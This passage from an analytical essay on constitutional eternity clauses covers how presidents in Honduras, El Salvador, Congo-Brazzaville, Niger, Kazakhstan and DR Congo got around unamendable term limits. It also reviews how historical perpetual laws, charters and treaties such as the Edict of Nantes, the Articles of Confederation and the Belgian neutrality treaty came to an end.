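### Are unamendable limits any safer?

Versteeg and colleagues sort the attempts by method and don't report separate success rates for unamendable and ordinary limits. The best-known challenges to unamendable limits suggest that the protection does little to stop a president who has decided to stay. Governments in Honduras, Congo-Brazzaville, the Central African Republic, El Salvador and Kazakhstan found a legal route past such a limit. Niger's president also got past one, but soldiers removed him six months later. These are a few famous cases, so their success rate can't be compared directly with the two-thirds rate for all attempts.

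It also leaves out presidents who never tried. Mauritania's constitution makes its two-term limit unamendable, and its presidents swear not to support any change to it. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had taken power in a coup in 2008, left office in 2019 although members of his own party wanted him to stay. No Guatemalan president has served a second term under the 1985 constitution, which also makes its term limit unamendable. In Senegal, where the length of a president's term had been unamendable since 2016, Macky Sall tried to postpone the election of February 2024, but the Constitutional Council annulled the postponement, and he left office that April.

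An unamendable limit changes which methods a president can use. It rules out an ordinary amendment, which failed in fifteen of forty attempts, and leaves the president to rely on friendly judges or write a new constitution, methods that hardly ever failed. This could make the protection worse than none, but the presidents who used those methods may have succeeded because they already controlled the judges. A new constitution can also be risky for a president, as when Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe agreed to one and ended up with term limits for the first time.

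### Asking the judges: Honduras

Few constitutions have protected a term limit as heavily as the Honduran constitution of 1982. It limited presidents to a single four-year term and made both that rule and the clause protecting it unamendable. Anyone who promoted re-election could lose their citizenship. The political scientist Marsteintredet points out that most of Honduras's earlier constitutions were less strict, letting former presidents return after sitting out a term.

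In 2009 Honduran President Manuel Zelaya planned a vote on calling a constituent assembly. His opponents suspected that he wanted to end the ban on re-election. Congress and the courts opposed the vote, and the army seized him and flew him out of the country. For a time, every institution that could enforce the ban supported it, although a military coup was a questionable way to protect the constitution.

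In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. In April 2015 the chamber ruled for a former president and several members of Congress who had challenged the ban on presidential re-election. It held that the ban, the clause that made it unamendable and the penalties for promoting re-election violated rights such as free expression and political participation. Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election. Landau (2015) observes in *Honduras* that the country went from some of the world's toughest presidential term limits to none.

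Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution*, stress that the Honduran court annulled part of the original constitution. This makes the ruling much harder to defend than the Bangladeshi decision on Article 7B, which parliament had added by amendment. The Honduran judges got their own authority from the constitution that contained the ban.

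The argument about free expression had some merit, because a country shouldn't punish people for proposing a constitutional change. But the judges could have struck down those penalties and kept the term limit. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, point out that the ban had become inconvenient for the same political forces that removed Zelaya in 2009.

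### El Salvador uses two routes in four years

Article 248 of El Salvador's 1983 constitution forbade any amendment to the rules on alternation in the presidency. Other articles barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. On 1 May 2021 a newly elected assembly, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber and appointed replacements. That September the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run for a second consecutive term if he stepped aside six months before it began. Bukele took leave at the end of 2023 and won the February 2024 election with nearly 85% of the valid votes.

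The ruling allowed re-election only once, so the government changed the text to go further. Any amendment had previously needed the approval of two successive assemblies, with an election in between. In January 2025 the assembly completed an amendment that let a single assembly change the constitution with a three-quarters majority. In July it used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election, and passed the bill on the day its sponsors introduced it. Bukele's allies had first reinterpreted the limit and then used a two-step amendment, changing the amendment procedure before the limit itself. Albert's proposal for two votes separated by an election is meant to prevent this, but it would have needed independent judges to enforce it.

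The July reform also extended the term from five to six years, brought the next election forward to 2027 and abolished the penalty for promoting re-election, according to ABC News' *El Salvador's ruling party clears the way for Bukele's 3rd term* (2026). Bukele defends indefinite re-election by saying 90% of developed countries allow it for their heads of government. Many do, but most of those leaders are prime ministers whom parliament can dismiss at any time.

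Bukele registered as a candidate on 19 November 2026, and a win would keep him in office until 2033 (Diario Co Latino, *Bukele busca quedarse en el poder hasta 2033*, 2026). In August, *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) found only two opposition candidates, whose parties together had the support of less than 3% of voters. Bukele is popular largely because the murder rate has collapsed, though his government has imprisoned more than 90,000 people under a long state of emergency. He might well have won a fair referendum on his term limit, but the government never held one.

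El Salvador also counts against a promising argument in *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020), that presidents are more likely to obey a term limit if they can hope to return after a break. El Salvador let former presidents run again after ten years. Bukele, who was 42 when he ran again in 2024, could have waited and still been a fairly young candidate. But ten years is a long wait, and a shorter one might have been more tempting.

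### A new constitution, a new count

In 2015, Congo-Brazzaville's constitution barred President Denis Sassou Nguesso from running again. Adopted in 2002, it allowed two seven-year terms, made the number of terms unamendable, and excluded candidates over 70. He was 71. His government drafted a new constitution with three five-year terms and no upper age limit, and put it to a referendum that October. Security forces killed at least four people at protests a few days before the vote. The official result was about 93% in favour, and Sassou Nguesso won the 2016 election.

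Versteeg and colleagues count this as an amendment, probably because the government's main aim was to change the president's terms. Legally it was a new constitution, so the eternity clause didn't stop it. In Roznai's theory, such a clause binds the people's agents but leaves the people free to adopt a new constitution. Sassou Nguesso's government chose the drafters, wrote the question and counted the votes, so it's hard to see the referendum as the people acting without their agents.

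In the Central African Republic, a court tried to stop the same manoeuvre. President Faustin-Archange Touadéra's second term was due to end in 2026, and the 2016 constitution barred any amendment to the length or number of presidential terms. In September 2022 the Constitutional Court annulled his decree setting up a committee to draft a new constitution. The next month, the government forced the court's president, Danièle Darlan, into retirement. Under new leadership, the court let a referendum go ahead in July 2023, and officials reported that 95% had voted yes. The new constitution lengthened the term to seven years and removed the limit on the number of terms. Touadéra won re-election in December 2025.

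Kazakhstan's limit lasted less than four years. In 2022, after deadly unrest in January, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed limiting presidents to a single seven-year term. Parliament adopted the rule that September and declared it unchangeable. Tokayev won an early election in November for a term ending in 2029. In March 2026 voters approved a new constitution, which took effect on 1 July. It merged the two houses of parliament and gave the president more power over appointments.

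Six days later the Constitutional Court ruled that Tokayev could run again in 2029, because his current term doesn't count under the new constitution, according to ABC News' *Kazakhstan's top court rules that President Tokayev can seek another term* (2026). Tokayev had asked for the ruling himself, as Radio Azattyq's *Токаев может баллотироваться на новый президентский срок* (2026) reports. The judges' reasoning, quoted in Lenta.ru's *Новая конституция Казахстана «обнулила» президентские сроки Токаева* (2026), applied to anyone holding one of the affected offices under the 1995 constitution. The one-term limit remains, but Tokayev, the first president it was meant to bind, can now serve two terms, in addition to the years he served before 2022. He hasn't yet used the ruling.

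### Niger: the president wins, then loses

Mamadou Tandja's second and last term as president of Niger was due to end in December 2009, and the 1999 constitution made the two-term limit unamendable. That May he announced a referendum to give himself three more years, during which he would replace the constitution with one that allowed unlimited terms. The Constitutional Court advised that the referendum would be unconstitutional, and Tandja dissolved parliament. The court then annulled the plan. He replaced the judges and began ruling by decree, using emergency powers that required the approval of the parliament he had dissolved.

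The opposition boycotted the August referendum, and the government reported 90% in favour. Versteeg and colleagues treat this as an attempted amendment, in line with their finding that no president ignored the constitution outright. But it was at least as close to open disregard, because Tandja held a vote that the country's highest constitutional judges had forbidden, after dismissing the only two bodies that could lawfully have restrained him. He did keep up legal appearances, with a referendum, a new constitution and parliamentary elections.

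Unions and civil society groups protested. The Economic Community of West African States suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze their aid. On 18 February 2010 soldiers overthrew President Mamadou Tandja. The army then oversaw the writing of a new constitution, which restored the limit of two five-year terms and made it unamendable again.

President Mahamadou Issoufou obeyed the restored limit and left office in 2021 after two terms. In July 2023 soldiers overthrew his elected successor, Mohamed Bazoum, and suspended the constitution, which showed that the army could remove a president who was obeying it as easily as one who had broken it.

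### DR Congo, where the outcome is still open

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has twice tested the term limit in its 2006 constitution, which allows a president two five-year terms. Article 220 makes both the number and the length of terms unamendable. Joseph Kabila's second term ended in December 2016, but the government repeatedly delayed the election, and the Constitutional Court ruled that he could stay until a successor took over. After large protests, deaths and mediation by the Catholic bishops, he left in January 2019, two years late, without having managed to remove the limit.

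His successor, Félix Tshisekedi, must leave office at the end of 2028. He says he hasn't sought a third term but would accept one if the people wanted it. Lawmakers passed a bill on referendums in June 2026, and opponents warned of a "constitutional coup", as allAfrica's *DR Congo Referendum Bill Intensifies Constitutional Standoff* (2026) reports.

The Constitutional Court approved the bill in late July. AllAfrica's *DRC Court Clears Path to Change a Constitution* (2026) explains how the bill could be used to change the protected articles. If a "major dysfunction" paralyses state institutions, the president convenes a panel of experts and sends its conclusions to a constituent assembly. The assembly can approve them by a three-fifths majority, and voters then decide in a referendum. Because the president starts the process, it matters a great deal who decides whether the institutions are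 paralysed.

Parliament approved the referendum law in October, and Tshisekedi signed it on 9 November, according to The Straits Times' *Congolese president signs contested referendum law amid fears over third-term bid* (2026). He hasn't set a date for a referendum. He has also suggested that the 2028 elections may be delayed if rebels still hold parts of the east, so he could follow Kabila's example and stay in office without changing the constitution.

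The main opposition leaders formed a coalition in May called C64, after the article that gives citizens the right to resist an unconstitutional seizure of power. They postponed nationwide protests in July after the African Union offered to mediate, as allAfrica's *Tensions Amid Constitutional Referendum* (2026) reports. Kabila now leads the rebel group M23 and has promised to end "tyranny", by force if necessary, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo Leader Opens Way for Third Term Under New Constitution* (2026).

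Tshisekedi's chances look better than Kabila's did. In a survey published in June by the Congolese research institute Ebuteli, more than 80% of respondents viewed him favourably, and Ebuteli finds civil society more divided than it was ten years ago. But presidents often overestimate such support. Versteeg and colleagues point out that people living under authoritarian governments may hide their real opinions from pollsters, so a small protest can suddenly become a very large one.

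### The people who refused

Popular resistance defeated twelve of the fifteen failed amendments in the survey. Four of the twelve presidents backed down quickly and eight fought on. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned down parliament to stop Blaise Compaoré from extending his 27 years in power. Some of his prominent allies had already left to form their own party, and the army then forced him to resign. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to the Congress building, and President Horacio Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he was backing down. People defended all of these term limits even though no eternity clause protected them.

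Governing parties can also block these attempts, as they did in Zambia and Nigeria when they turned against their own presidents. In Malawi in 2002, Bakili Muluzi's amendment fell three votes short after eight members of his party had campaigned against it. When he tried again with a more modest proposal, even business leaders opposed it, partly because they hoped a new president would give them government contracts.

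These people could have acted as they did without caring about the constitution for its own sake. Ambitious politicians wanted their turn, and generals could see that the president was losing. Term limits survive partly because such people have interests and loyalties of their own, which automated officials might lack. The same interests can also work against the limit. The Honduran politicians who defended it in 2009 had less reason to by 2015, when the president was one of their own.

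## How did earlier laws, charters and unions declared perpetual end?

Long before constitutions had eternity clauses, lawmakers tried to make decisions permanent by threatening anyone who proposed changing them. In 431 BC, at the start of the war with Sparta, the Athenian assembly set aside 1,000 talents, about 26 tonnes of silver, from the treasury on the Acropolis. According to Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), the city could spend this reserve only if an enemy fleet attacked it, and anyone who proposed using the money for another purpose, or put such a proposal to the vote, faced the death penalty.

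Athens left its reserve fund untouched for nineteen years, through a plague and the loss of its main fleet in Sicily. Then in 412 BC Chios, its greatest remaining ally, changed sides, and the Athenians expected others to follow. Thucydides reports that they first lifted the penalty for proposing to spend the money, and then voted to spend it on ships. Portugal amended its constitution in the same two steps 2,400 years later. As Thucydides describes it, the penalty did not apply to proposals to lift it, so the first step was legal.

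The rule could still count as a success, because the silver was there when Athens had little else, and the city fought on for eight more years.

### Punishing the proposer

A death penalty for proposing a change works by making it dangerous to go first. Even if most citizens privately want to repeal a law, no one will risk death to find out whether the others agree. Once a crisis makes the general opinion obvious, proposing repeal is safe and the penalty has no effect. Such a penalty can therefore delay a change for a long time, but it is weakest in an emergency.

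The orator Demosthenes told an Athenian jury about the Greek city of Locri, where anyone proposing a new law did so with a noose around his neck. If the proposal failed, the citizens strangled him. Demosthenes said the city had passed only one new law in many years. He was arguing against a rival's law, so he may have exaggerated.

Athens more often used fines. Blok (2022), in *Ten Thousand*, finds that Athenian decrees traditionally fined private citizens up to 50 drachmae and officials up to 100. Fines of 1,000 drachmae appeared by the 430s BC, and seven surviving decrees from about 430 to 414 set fines of 10,000, roughly twenty-seven years' wages for a skilled worker. Two of the seven threatened private citizens who acted or spoke against the decree. The other five threatened officials who failed to carry it out, since neglect can endanger a promise as much as a proposal to repeal it.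 These officials included guards at the Hellespont who held up grain shipments.

The two decrees aimed at citizens concerned Athens's dealings with the cities of Phaselis and Aphytis. This fits the explanation in *Athenian Democracy and Legal Change* (Schwartzberg, 2004) that entrenching some decisions made Athens's promises more credible. The Athenians were proud of how easily they could change their laws, but this made them a difficult ally.

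### Carolina's owners break their own rule

In 1669 the eight English lords who owned the colony of Carolina tried to make its system of government permanent. The preamble, reproduced in Great Thinkers' *Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina*, bound them and their heirs "in the most binding ways that can be devised." The text ended by declaring itself the "sacred and unalterable form and rule of government of Carolina forever." People often attribute the document to the philosopher John Locke, who worked for the owners. Michalak stresses in *Carolina returns* that the owners paid him for making copies but wrote and signed the document themselves. Historians still disagree about how much of it was Locke's.

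The constitutions included safeguards against gradual change. Every act of the colony's parliament would lapse after a hundred years because, according to the text in *The two charters granted by King Charles IId*, an accumulation of laws would "by Degrees always change the right Foundations of the Original Government." Another article banned all written commentary on the constitutions, which would have made them harder to reinterpret. A later version, transcribed by the early modern English research project Linguistic DNA, required everyone taking office to sign a promise to defend the constitutions with their "utmost Power."

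The owners were the first to abandon the original text, approving a revised version within a year and issuing others in 1682 and 1698. Many colonists rejected the revisions, pointing out that six of the owners had put their seals to the version of July 1669 as unalterable. They were using a clause meant to protect the owners' plan against the owners. The owners suspended the constitutions in 1690, and the colonists never accepted the shortened version of 1698. Much of the system, with its hereditary nobles and manorial courts, was never put into practice.

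### The one law an absolute king could not change

Denmark's King's Law of 1665 lasted much longer. After a ruinous war with Sweden, King Frederick III pressured the nobles into giving up their right to elect the king, then had the estates sign over absolute power. He first planned for each king to pass this power on by will, but his adviser Dietrich Reinkingk saw a danger that a later king might divide the realm among his sons. Reinkingk recommended a written law that no successor could change (Gottschalck 2025, *The Image of Crisis in the Danish Sovereignty Act (1661)*). The resulting law confirmed absolute rule "for a thousand generations."

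The king could make, interpret or annul any law except this one, which "must remain irrevocable", according to Coxe's English summary in *Travels in Denmark*. Suggesting a change to it was treason. The government did not print the law until 1709, so before then few people outside the court could have known exactly what it said.

"Absolute" comes from a Latin word meaning released, in this case from the laws, so a constitution for an absolute king is a contradiction in theory, as Gottschalck points out in *Kongeloven (1665)*. Denmark's King's Law barred the king only from changing the law itself, abandoning the Lutheran faith or dividing the realm. No one could enforce these limits, because the law recognised no judge above the king except God. When Frederick VI had to give up Norway in 1814, after backing the losing side in the Napoleonic Wars, no Danish court could object that he was dividing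 the realm.

Denmark's King's Law lasted as long as the country's kings wanted absolute rule. In March 1848, with revolutions spreading across Europe and thousands of people marching on his palace, Frederick VII agreed to give it up. The constitution of June 1849 repealed most of the law after 183 years. The law's treason clause could not prevent the change, because the king it protected was making it himself. Two articles on the royal family still apply, one of which prevents ordinary courts from trying Danish princes and princesses.

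### Two perpetual edicts

Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in April 1598 to end more than thirty years of religious war. He called it "perpetual and irrevocable." It gave Protestants freedom of conscience, the right to worship in certain places, access to public office, and special courts with both Catholic and Protestant judges. Separate grants let them keep garrisons in dozens of towns, so for a generation they could defend the edict's terms themselves.

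French Protestants first lost the military power to defend the Edict of Nantes. Louis XIII's army starved the Protestant port of La Rochelle into surrender in 1628, and the next year the king took away the Protestants' remaining strongholds but confirmed their religious rights. From the 1660s, Louis XIV's officials treated whatever the edict did not expressly permit as forbidden, and demolished hundreds of Protestant churches. From 1681 they also quartered soldiers in Protestant homes until the families converted. When Louis XIV revoked the edict in October 1685, he argued that most Protestants had become Catholics and no longer needed it. He declared the revocation, like the edict, perpetual and irrevocable, but Louis XVI restored some of the Protestants' civil rights in 1787.

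In French royal law, "perpetual" mostly meant that an edict had no expiry date. A king could still replace it with another edict issued with the same formalities, so the word gave Protestants much less protection than their garrisons had.

Holland's Perpetual Edict lasted less than five years. In August 1667 the States of Holland, the assembly that governed the richest Dutch province, abolished for ever the office of stadtholder, which the princes of Orange had used to lead the province and its troops. Johan de Witt, Holland's chief official, wanted to keep the young Prince William from regaining the office, and the assembly required its members and town governments to swear to uphold the edict. According to a well-known story, one of de Witt's relatives poked at the document with a penknife, saying he wanted to see what steel could do against parchment.

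In June 1672 Louis XIV's armies overran much of the Dutch Republic. Crowds in one town after another demanded that William of Orange be made stadtholder. At the start of July the States released their members from the oath, repealed the edict and appointed him. In August a mob in The Hague killed de Witt and his brother. Gaspar Fagel, who had helped draft the edict and now worked for William, succeeded de Witt.

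An oath of this kind depends on whoever can release people from it. In Holland, the assembly that had made the rule could also excuse everyone from keeping it, as the Athenians had lifted their own penalty. Both commitments ended in wartime emergencies, though Holland gave up its form of government and Athens only a financial rule.

### A perpetual union replaced after eight years

The first American constitution, in force from March 1781, was titled the Articles of Confederation and Perpetual Union. Its last article said that the union "shall be perpetual" and that every state must observe the Articles "inviolably." Any change needed the agreement of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. However, Congress could not force a state to obey, and the text set no penalty for breach.

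The unanimity rule soon made the Articles almost impossible to amend. Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty in 1782, and New York later blocked another. The delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 therefore provided that their new constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of them approved it, in special conventions rather than their legislatures. The new government began work in March 1789 without Rhode Island and North Carolina. In *The Federalist*, James Madison defended bypassing the unanimity rule as a necessity. He also argued that when one party to a treaty breaks it, the others are free to leave, and every state had broken the Articles in some way.

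Madison's treaty argument would have justified secession equally well, and Southern politicians later used a similar one. But the Constitution had kept the union and its debts while replacing the Articles of Confederation, the document that declared the union perpetual. In April 1869, after the Union army had already defeated the secession, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Texas v. White* that Texas had never legally left. Chief Justice Salmon Chase reasoned that states could not dissolve a union that was declared perpetual in 1781 and then made "more perfect" by the Constitution.

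### The Irish church and the sovereign parliament

Three months after that ruling, the British Parliament disestablished the Protestant church in Ireland, whose established status it had guaranteed for ever. The 1800 acts that joined Great Britain and Ireland had also merged their Protestant churches. Under those acts, the united church's doctrine and government were to remain in force "for ever", and its preservation as the established church was an "essential and fundamental" part of the union. The acts set no penalty for breach, and the Irish parliament, which had negotiated these terms, could not enforce them because it had voted itself out of existence.

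Only about one person in eight in Ireland belonged to the established church, while most were Catholics. William Gladstone's Liberals won the 1868 election after promising to disestablish the church, and the Irish Church Act passed in July 1869. The guarantee had lasted sixty-nine years. A clergyman, Canon Selwyn, asked the courts whether the act conflicted with the queen's coronation oath, and in 1872 the judges replied that no court could question the validity of an act of Parliament.

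This reasoning rests on parliamentary sovereignty, which in British law means that Parliament can make or unmake any law. If the Parliament of 1800 could have bound later ones, the Parliament of 1869 would have had less power than its predecessor and so would not have been sovereign. Because no parliament can permanently limit the next, judges apply the later act when two conflict, even if the earlier one says it will last "for ever". Albert Venn Dicey, the jurist who gave the doctrine its standard form in 1885, used the unions with Scotland and Ireland as examples.

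British courts accept that Parliament can do anything except limit its successors. Hart thought this was a fact about the courts' practice that could have been otherwise, not a logical requirement of sovereignty. A sovereign parliament could instead have the power to do anything at all, including limiting its successors for good, which would make an eternity clause possible. In a related objection in 1953, the Scottish judge Lord Cooper called unlimited parliamentary sovereignty an English principle and asked why the parliament created by the 1707 union should have inherited it, when Scotland's own parliament had no such tradition.

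British judges have mostly agreed with Dicey. Unionist politicians from Northern Ireland argued that the trade rules adopted after Brexit broke another promise in the 1800 acts, that people in Northern Ireland would trade on the same footing as those in Great Britain. In February 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that later legislation had modified that promise.

The British Parliament can bind its successors in practice by handing power to people it no longer controls. Under the Canada Act 1982, no later British act will apply to Canada. Parliament could repeal that provision, but Canadian judges and police would ignore the repeal. The promise is reliable in large part because the people who enforce it work for Canada.

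### France in 1940 and Albania in 1928

Modern eternity clauses were supposed to be stronger than earlier laws declared perpetual, because a written constitution stood above parliament. France's clause of 1884 banned proposals to revise the republican form of government, but set no penalty for making one. It held for fifty-six years, until Germany defeated France in June 1940.

On 10 July the members of both houses met in Vichy and voted by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Philippe Pétain's government write a new constitution. The text never mentioned abolishing the republic, and it gave the power to "the government of the Republic", under Pétain's authority. The next day Pétain declared himself head of the "French State", took over lawmaking and annulled the article on electing a president. The jurist Georges Liet-Veaux later called this kind of change a fraud on the constitution, because it used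 the amendment procedure to destroy what the procedure was meant to serve.

The vote gave officials the kind of legal cover that Thomas Dehler later hoped to deny a German dictator. When Pétain required judges to swear loyalty to him in 1941, only one, Paul Didier, refused. A more explicit clause probably would not have changed many minds, since German troops occupied more than half the country. But the existing clause helped those who wanted the republic back. In August 1944 Charles de Gaulle's provisional government declared that the republic had never legally ceased to exist and annulled the vote of July 1940, so in theory it did not need to found a new state.

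Albania's President Ahmet Zogu more openly replaced the 1925 constitution, which had made the republic unamendable, with one that made the monarchy unamendable. He arranged for a constituent assembly, which proclaimed him King Zog on 1 September 1928. The new constitution also made the country's independence, territory, democratic principles and capital city unamendable. Neither the 1925 clause nor its successor had the support of independent judges or soldiers who might have resisted him.

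Italy invaded in April 1939, and Zog fled. An assembly that met under the occupation offered the crown to the king of Italy. Albania still had a monarchy, as the clause required, but had lost its independence, which the clause also protected.

### The record in a table

The table includes simple repeal, although it is not one of the six ways out of an eternity clause. In royal France and in Britain, calling a law perpetual did not stop the lawmaker from repealing it. "Lasted" is the time from the date of the promise, or from when it took effect, to its formal end.

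The table shows how people have got out of perpetual commitments, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such commitments fail, because it includes only those that ended. Historians also remember broken promises better when a war or massacre surrounded them. A fair sample would include the perpetual laws still in force and the many that lapsed without anyone noticing.

| Commitment | Words of permanence | Penalty for breach | Lasted | Way out |
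|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens's reserve, 431 BC | No use except against an attacking fleet | Death for proposing another use | 19 years | Two-step amendment |
| Edict of Nantes, 1598 | "Perpetual and irrevocable" | None that could reach the king | 87 years | Reinterpretation, then repeal |
| Danish King's Law, 1665 | "For a thousand generations" | Treason to suggest a change | 183 years | Replacement |
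| Holland's Perpetual Edict, 1667 | Stadtholder abolished for ever | Breaking an oath | Under 5 years | Two-step amendment |
| Carolina's constitutions, 1669 | "Unalterable"; "forever" | Breaking a signed promise | 21 years, never fully applied | Open disregard |
| Articles of Confederation, 1781 | Union "shall be perpetual" | None | 8 years | Replacement |
| Irish church establishment, 1800 | "For ever" | None | 69 years | Simple repeal |
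| French republic, 1884 | No proposal for revision allowed | None | 56 years | Replacement after military defeat |
| Albanian republic, 1925 | Unamendable | None known | 3 years | Replacement |
| Albanian monarchy and independence, 1928 | Unamendable | None known | 10 years | Overthrow by invasion |

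## How have treaties meant to last for ever fared?

A king or a sovereign parliament could repeal its own perpetual laws, but a state that signs a perpetual treaty makes a promise that the other state can refuse to release it from. This ought to make treaties harder to escape than laws, although the other state usually has only its own army and its allies to enforce the promise, and international law gives states several ways to leave a treaty.

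### What the law allows

States must keep their treaties, with exceptions listed in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Much of the convention restates older custom, so courts apply those parts even to treaties it doesn't cover.

Article 54 lets a state leave a treaty in any way the treaty provides for. It also lets the parties end any treaty if they all agree, even one they promised never to end, so treaties have no real equivalent of an eternity clause.

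Under Article 56, if a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, a state may not leave it on its own unless the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Lawyers often give alliances as an example of treaties a state may leave, and border treaties as an example of those it may not. A state with an implied right to leave must give a year's notice.

Article 60 lets a state end or suspend a two-sided treaty if the other party repudiates it or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has many members, the others must agree unanimously to end it with the offender, but a state that the breach particularly affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Article 60 exempts rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so a government may not mistreat prisoners of war because the enemy does.

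Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, is a narrow exception, though it may look like the most dangerous one for a permanent promise because circumstances always change in the end. A state can rely on it only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state can't use it to escape a border treaty or to benefit from a change that its own breach caused.

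Drafters who want a treaty to last have three main options. They can call it *perpetual*, which suggests that they didn't mean to let any party leave on its own, although a serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances can still end it. They can give it *unlimited duration*, which means only that it has no expiry date, and the same article may let any party leave on a few months' notice. Or they can say nothing about ending or leaving the treaty, in which case Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies.

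Lawyers still disagree about whether a state may leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes one camp that thinks states have an inherent right to leave unless they clearly gave it up, and another that thinks leaving is incompatible with the duty to keep treaties, at least for peace and border treaties. Treaties that expressly rule out leaving are rare. Helfer's example is the 1934 treaty between the United States and Cuba, under which the US lease of Guantánamo Bay continues until both governments agree to end it or the United States abandons the base.

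### Changed circumstances on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both communist states, signed a treaty to jointly build and run a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing the danger to the environment. Czechoslovakia then built a version on its own territory that would divert most of the river into a canal. In May 1992, before the diversion began, Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days.

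Hungary told the International Court of Justice that almost everything had changed since the 1977 treaty. Both countries had replaced communism with market economies, the project looked less profitable, and scientists and lawyers took environmental damage more seriously. The treaty had no termination clause, so Hungary had to rely on one of the grounds in the Vienna Convention.

In 1997 the judges rejected all of Hungary's grounds. They said the project was meant to produce electricity, control floods and improve navigation, and that political and economic conditions in 1977 were not tied closely enough to those aims to be an essential basis of the agreement. The fall in expected profits was too small to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty allowed the parties to adapt to it. The court concluded that states may plead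 a fundamental change "only in exceptional cases," and few changes will qualify if the collapse of the Soviet bloc did not.

Hungary's argument from breach failed too. Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the river in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice of termination, and Hungary's own earlier breach had contributed to the diversion. The court also rejected the idea that violations by both sides had ended the treaty, since other states might then escape their treaties in the same way. Even a genuine emergency would have excused Hungary from its duties only temporarily.

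The treaty therefore stayed in force, but the judges had no way to make two unwilling governments manage the river together. Hungary has never built its dam at Nagymaros, and Slovakia, which took over Czechoslovakia's side of the project, runs the power station at Gabčíkovo by itself.

### Few exits, many exit clauses

States rarely use their right to withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. At least one member had left 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war, partly because members had more time to leave them.

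In ten of the twelve five-year periods Helfer examined, withdrawals came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications recorded up to then, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. At a constant 0.2% a year, a state would have an even chance of still belonging to a treaty after almost 350 years, while a constitution has an even chance of surviving for about nineteen. This comparison is too favourable to treaties, because a constitution ends when its country replaces it, whereas a multilateral treaty can continue after a member leaves.

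Helfer's count also leaves out the treaties that matter most here. He excluded those that forbid withdrawal or have no clause allowing it, so the count doesn't include states that left "perpetual" treaties. He excluded treaties between two parties as well, although states denounce these much more often and one denunciation is enough to end them.

A state that ignores a treaty without denouncing it doesn't show up in any list of exits. It may cheat in secret or not bother to carry out its obligations. If every party does this for long enough, the treaty falls into desuetude, meaning it has gone out of use although nobody has formally ended it. Foreign ministries sometimes go through their files and denounce a few such treaties, but they have little reason to hurry.

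*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined international economic organisations since 1950. About 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and the other 38% were "zombies", which still existed but did little. A count of formal endings would have missed nearly all the zombies. The study covered organisations, not treaties in general, but a treaty without a staff or a budget is even easier to neglect.

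However, many recorded exits are harmless. When a government ratifies a new labour convention, it may automatically leave the one being replaced. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, with peaks during decolonisation and at the end of the Cold War. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan were among the countries most likely to leave treaties, even allowing for how many they had joined. These countries are not among the world's worst treaty-breakers, so a withdrawal is weak evidence of contempt for international law.

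Most treaties are not meant to be permanent. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70% had a clause allowing withdrawal and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state stop performing some obligations without leaving. Her book *The Continent of International Law* adds that most agreements have a fixed term, including more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, had no time limit, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

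Modern drafters therefore seldom try to make a treaty last for ever. The table lists the best-known attempts alongside some modern treaties without an end date. "Lasted" is the time from signature until the treaty ended or a party openly broke it.

| Treaty | Promise | Lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman–Persian peace, 532 | "Endless" peace | 8 years | Persian invasion |
| English–Scottish peace, 1502 | Perpetual peace | 11 years | Scottish invasion |
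| Belgian neutrality, 1839 | "Perpetually neutral" | 75 years | German invasion |
| Fort Laramie, 1868 | War to cease "for ever" | Under 9 years | War and seizure of land |
| Panama Canal grant, 1903 | US control "in perpetuity" | 75 years | New treaty |
| Hungarian–Yugoslav friendship, 1940 | "Eternal friendship" | 4 months | Hungarian invasion |
| Indus Waters Treaty, 1960 | In force until both sides agree to end it | 64 years until India suspended it | Disputed |
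| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited duration | 30 years | US withdrawal |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited duration | 31 years | US withdrawal |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Unlimited duration | Still in force | Five members left |

Most of the treaties in this table failed, as did most of the laws and charters in the earlier one. The Anglo-Portuguese alliance, the Franco-Swiss peace and the Canandaigua treaty between the United States and the Iroquois nations are exceptions.

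### Three eternal friendships

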